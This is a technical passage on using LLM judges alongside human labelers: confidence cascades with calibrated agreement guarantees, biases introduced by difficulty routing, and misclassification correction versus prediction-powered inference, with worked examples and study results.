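A judge's uncertainty can also decide who labels an item, as in the HyPAC and Wayfair routers. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built a cascade of models for comparing two texts. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to a more expensive model, and if no model is confident enough, the cascade gives no verdict. To measure confidence, they show the model examples of several annotators' choices, ask it to imitate each annotator, and check how much the imitations agree.

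They set the thresholds with a calibration set of human labels. Starting from the strictest threshold, the procedure lowers it step by step and calculates an upper confidence limit on the rate of disagreement with people. It stops before the limit exceeds the chosen tolerance, α. The resulting guarantee is

P(verdict agrees with the human majority, given that a judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In a test on summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the cascade gave verdicts on 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, it gave verdicts on 79.1% of pairs with over 80% agreement, and the two cheaper models gave 88.1% of those verdicts.

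The guarantee covers average agreement over accepted items that resemble the calibration set. It doesn't cover the items that go to people, or any particular topic. Agreement could be 95% on 90% of the accepted items and 45% on the rest, and the average would still be 90%. What "human majority" means also depends on who labeled the calibration set. If specialists labeled its hard items and generalists its easy ones, the guarantee applies to a different standard for hard items than for easy ones.

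Newer methods are designed to give similar guarantees. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted comparisons, and *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) lets a judge abstain and pass the pair to a person.

Such guarantees usually assume independent items. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a standard guarantee on 32 web tasks that AI agents had attempted eight times each. Attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together. With a 20% error limit, the standard method allowed a judge to decide 98% of cases. When they resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time, more than the 5% the guarantee allows. The guarantee held in their simulations, so the evidence of failure comes from this one dataset. A labeling project with many answers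 to each prompt should still calibrate by resampling prompts instead of answers.

In a cascade, the judge's errors and the choice of rater share a cause. An ambiguous prompt, for example, makes the judge more likely to be wrong and more likely to hand the item to a person. Suppose a judge is confident on 8,000 items and right on 95% of them, and unsure on 2,000 and right on 60%. If people label only the 2,000 unsure items, the judge's measured accuracy will be 60%, although its accuracy on all 10,000 is 88%. Nobody will check the 400 items on which it was confident but wrong.

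The human annotators are also hard to assess, because they have labeled only items on which the judge is a poor standard of comparison. Sending them a random 5% of the items the judge labeled confidently, or 400 items, would help here too. Their labels would give an estimate of the judge's 5% error rate on those items with a standard error of about one percentage point.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

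Once people have labeled some items, the team can use their labels to correct the judge's average over all items. The two common methods make different assumptions about which items people labeled.

Misclassification correction, also called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the judge's error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. The estimate is

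share of good answers = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge passes 90% of good answers, 30% of bad ones, and 66% overall, the estimated share of good answers is (0.66 − 0.3) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3), or 60%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the judge has to be better than guessing. A judge that guesses passes good and bad answers at the same rate, so the denominator is zero.

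Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average error:

share of good answers = judge's pass rate on all answers − (judge's pass rate − human pass rate on the labeled answers)

If the judge passes 66% of all answers, and its pass rate on the labeled answers is 6 percentage points higher than people's, the estimate is again 60%.

The next example has a judge that is good on easy answers and poor on hard ones.

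| Answers | Share of all answers | Truly good | Judge passes good ones | Judge passes bad ones | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 70% | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 70% | 40% | 52% |

Overall, 64% of the answers are good and the judge passes 64.8%. Ignoring random error, the two corrections give these estimates:

| Which answers people labeled | Misclassification correction | Prediction-powered inference |
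|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| An earlier batch, half of it good, with the same overall judge error rates | 64.0% | 60.5% |
| Only hard answers | 82.7% | 52.8% |

Prediction-powered inference requires the judge's average error to be the same on the labeled answers as on the rest, which random sampling ensures. Misclassification correction works even if the labeled set has more bad answers than usual, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same there as elsewhere. A difficulty router violates both assumptions. In the last row, both corrected estimates are far worse than the uncorrected 64.8%.

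*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for labeling that depends on the item. Like Zrnic and Candès's method, the formula works only if the router sends at least a few answers of every kind to people.

With random labeling, prediction-powered inference is usually better than misclassification correction. Chen and colleagues proved that its large-sample variance is never higher. They also tested both methods on three pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, using human votes on a random 10% of each pair's 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% confidence intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with misclassification correction, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with a tuned version of prediction-powered inference that relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. But by the usual formula, the 41 to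 49 human votes alone would give intervals at most about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges, which were weak, seem to have added little or nothing.

Error rates that differ between groups can be a worse problem than wide intervals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two chatbots, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

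| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Misclassification correction, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Misclassification correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Assuming the same error rates for both chatbots more than doubled the judge's error. Falsely assuming the same error rates for easy and hard items breaks the link between panels in the same way. Prediction-powered inference at least got the direction right, but its estimate is still too high. This is probably because of which questions happened to be in the labeled set, since the method relies mostly on human labels when the judge is this poor.

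Checking the error rates first is useful but not sufficient. On mathematics questions, the judge's quality differed so little between the two chatbots that the difference could have been due to chance. The chatbots were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true difference.

### Measuring the judge's bias on hard items

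Both corrections treat the human label as the truth, so they can't estimate the gap between the panels unless some people label items the router would have sent to the other panel.

An AI judge that rates every item can make human labels on a small random sample more informative. Suppose specialists pass 45% of 2,000 hard answers and the judge passes 52%. The team gives a random 100 of these answers to generalists, who pass 58%, while the judge passes 53% of the same 100. Prediction-powered inference estimates that generalists would have passed 52 + (58 − 53) = 57% of all the hard answers, 12 points more than the specialists did. The judge doesn't have to be equally strict on easy and hard answers, because the calculation measures its bias on the hard ones.

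The judge helps more when its labels correlate more strongly with the generalists' labels. At a correlation of 0.7, the tuned method needs about half as many human labels for the same precision, while at 0.3 it needs only about 9% fewer.
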